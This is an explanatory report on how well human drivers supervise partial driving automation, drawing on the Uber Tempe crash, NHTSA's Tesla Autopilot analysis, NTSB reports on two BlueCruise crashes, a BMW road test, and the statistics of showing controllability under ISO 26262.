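Bazilinskyy and colleagues chose expert participants to find out how a good driver should behave. In November 2024, eight professional driving assessors rode through Dutch traffic jams in a Wizard-of-Oz car, which a hidden professional drove. The assessors sat in the back with a dummy steering wheel and a live video of the road.

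The car issued 84 takeover requests, and the assessors also took control 43 times without one, often to keep up with traffic or avoid annoying other drivers. Most kept watching the road and mirrors, although they were free to look away. One attributed his alertness to his job, and another said ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less often. Having to describe their thoughts aloud may also have kept the assessors attentive.

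Ordinary drivers may become less attentive as they get used to automation. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a road study by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues (2024), in which new users of partial automation did more activities unrelated to driving over time and felt less uncomfortable about not monitoring the car closely.

Training does not guarantee attention either. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found that 18 of its operators had broken its ban on phone use. The company rarely checked the videos unless someone had reported a possible violation, so there may have been more.

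### What the car left to the operator in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was dark, but the road had street lighting. The vehicle's data and video show what the automation and the operator did:

| Time | Automation | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 s before impact | | Looks down towards the centre console |
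| 5.6 s before | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 1.2 s before | Recognises an emergency but holds back from braking for 1 second | |
| About 1 s before | | Looks up |
| 0.2 s before | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 s before | | Begins to steer |
| 0.7 s after impact | | Brakes |

The automation reclassified the pedestrian several times and each time discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the vehicle's path. It gave the operator no sign of danger for more than 4 seconds after first detecting her.

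Uber had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking violently in response to false alarms. The operator was supposed to recognise the emergency and intervene during that second, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. If the system still could not avoid a collision after the delay, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

Braking immediately might have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 30, assuming the braking force built up as fast as Uber's settings allowed. Those settings limited both how fast the force could build up and how strong it could get, so removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision.

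The vehicle's original safety systems might have warned the operator or braked. Volvo had equipped it with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's automation was active. Volvo and Uber considered their systems incompatible because the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could receive conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Volvo's warning system would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, about 1.5 seconds before the operator looked up. Automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the operator had not responded, the braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

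Without these systems, the operator had to detect the pedestrian herself, judge that the automation would not respond, and brake. She had a clear line of sight to the pedestrian from at least 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 107 metres. At about 44 mph, braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped the vehicle in 28 metres, so an attentive operator would have had about 4 seconds before needing to brake. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

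The operator began to steer about a second after looking up, faster than most response times in the experiments. She was probably reacting to what she saw rather than to the alert, which sounded less than 0.2 seconds before she steered. The long delay came from looking away, as in the experiments on distraction. She looked down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the vehicle was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds.

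### How long Autopilot drivers could have seen the hazard

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes between 2018 and August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Tesla's Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path.

For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard:

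| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes |
| --- | --- |
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

The hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds in more than half of these crashes. In 135 incidents where investigators could identify the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

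A driver who can see a vehicle may not immediately recognise that it is stationary. In the Seppelt and Lee model, drivers brake 1.5 seconds after the time to collision falls to 4 seconds. If the obstacle is stationary, they start braking 2.5 seconds away from it, or about 78 metres at 70 mph. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared would stop in about 61 metres. By this rough estimate, a driver who was watching the road and responded as the model describes could avoid many of the hazards that were visible for 5 seconds or more.

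The crash data also support the finding that holding the wheel does not ensure that a driver will respond. According to Fortune (2022), NHTSA found earlier in its investigation that many drivers had their hands on the wheel but did not act to avoid the crash. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. Nearly all the drivers in the takeover experiments would have needed more time than that.

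Mode confusion also appears in crash records. Turning the wheel hard enough to override Autopilot's steering switched the steering off but left cruise control on. NHTSA identified 111 crashes in which drivers seem to have switched off the steering this way without meaning to. In 43 of the 55 that investigators examined in detail, the crash came less than 5 seconds after the override.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's warnings had not kept drivers sufficiently engaged. Its analysis covers only crashes before Tesla recalled the system in December 2023, so it does not show how drivers responded after Tesla changed the software.

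### Two BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. In February 2024, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph hit a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing its driver. Eight days later, another Ford hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph, killing both drivers. Both crashes happened at night, and the data show that neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered before impact.

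In both cases, the vehicle ahead swerved around the stationary car just before the Ford hit it. The NTSB concluded that the navigation system had probably distracted the San Antonio driver, and that the Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone. It also blamed overreliance on the automation in both crashes, though in Philadelphia it is hard to separate the effect of overreliance from that of alcohol. The Gothenburg researchers had staged almost the same situation on a test track, but nearly all of their drivers who crashed were looking at the road.

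Above 65 mph, the Ford's adaptive cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles, to avoid braking by mistake for objects such as signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking could in principle respond at higher speeds, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the system to recognise a stationary vehicle reliably under such conditions. The drivers therefore faced a silent failure even though the cruise control was working as designed.

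Ford's driver-monitoring camera gave an alert only after the driver had looked away continuously for 5 seconds, during which a car at 74.7 mph travels 167 metres. A brief glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without getting an alert. The system also could not distinguish watching the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB recommended that the system account for repeated short glances.

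### The successful rescues that crash files omit

In San Antonio, the driver ahead of the Ford changed lanes in time to avoid the stationary car. She told the NTSB that its tail and hazard lights were off. Investigators know about her response only because the Ford behind her crashed. When a driver supervising automation brakes in time to avoid a crash, usually nobody investigates.

The NHTSA percentages therefore do not show how often drivers fail. Suppose 10,000 drivers using automation each meet a hazard that the car cannot handle, and 100 of them crash. If 82 of those 100 braked late or not at all, the percentage in the crash files would be 82%, even though 99% of the drivers avoided a crash. It could still be 82% if 1,000 drivers crashed. To calculate a failure rate, researchers also need to know how many hazards drivers handled.

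Crash records are incomplete too. NHTSA found that Tesla received data largely from crashes that triggered airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States trigger an airbag. A car may also fail to send its data if it has no mobile signal or the crash damages its antenna.

Wang and Zhou's recordings have the opposite gap. They include successful interventions but are missing the hazards the driver never responded to. Combining the two sources would not give a reliable failure rate either, because they cover different drivers, cars and situations.

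### What a road test with 20 drivers can prove

A planned test avoids this problem because researchers expose every driver to the same fault and count both successes and failures. Witt, Raisch and colleagues ran such a test for BMW with 20 drivers on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona, and reported it in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*. The drives probably took place around 2022, because the paper describes an experiment from that year as very recent.

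The participants supervised simulated hands-free partial automation at about 65 to 70 mph. Twice, a safety driver in the passenger seat triggered a steering fault that made the car drift towards the right-hand shoulder. The first drift came with an urgent takeover request and the second without any alert. The safety driver triggered each fault only when the participant was attentive and no vehicle or object was in the way.

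Witt's team reported that every driver controlled both drifts. In the 18 cases with usable video, drivers took between 0.42 and 1.44 seconds to respond after the car began to move sideways. These times are similar to the fastest average in Mole's simulator experiment, 1.1 seconds for the most severe fault. Drivers responded significantly faster with the takeover request than without it. The silent drift always came second, so practice may have reduced this difference.

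Whether the drivers responded successfully depends partly on how success is defined. Several let one wheel cross the lane marking, and the safety driver sometimes helped to stabilise the car after the participant had reacted. In interviews, eight of 18 participants thought the system was responsible for the driving, although they had responded to the drifts.

If the true success rate is p and the drivers respond independently, the chance that all n succeed is pⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate:

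lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

If all 20 participants succeed, the lower bound is about 86%. The test is then good evidence that at least 86% of similar drivers would cope under the same conditions, but not that 99% would. Even if one driver in 10 would fail, all 20 participants would succeed in about 12% of such tests. If one of the 20 fails, the lower bound falls to about 78%.

To show a success rate of at least 99%, researchers need to test 299 drivers without a failure. If one driver fails, they need 473 in total. Testing 20 drivers 15 times each does not provide the same evidence, because each driver's responses are related and improve with practice.

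### From a success rate to a safety class

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how easily drivers or other people involved can avoid harm (controllability), how severe the harm could be, and how often the situation occurs. These ratings together determine how strict the safety requirements are.

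| Class | Controllability | People who can usually avoid harm | Successes needed without a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C0 | Controllable in general | | |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | 299 |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% | 29 |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | |

The last column gives the calculated sample size needed to show a success rate of at least 99% or 90% with 95% confidence. Engineers commonly accept 20 successes out of 20 as support for class C2, although the lower bound of 86% is slightly below the 90% threshold. Twenty people are too few to justify C1. Engineers can also use other evidence, such as expert judgment and earlier tests.

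A larger sample does not help if it consists of the wrong drivers. Witt and colleagues tested only attentive people, so 299 successes under the same conditions would still say nothing about a driver who is looking at a phone. For a fault that can occur at any time, the overall success rate is

a × p₁ + (1 − a) × p₂

where a is the share of time that drivers are attentive, p₁ is their success rate when attentive, and p₂ is their success rate when inattentive. Suppose drivers cope 99% of the time when attentive and 50% when inattentive. If they look away for 34% of the time, as the operator in Tempe did, the overall rate is about 82%. The same fault would then fall into C3, even though a test with attentive drivers would point to C1.
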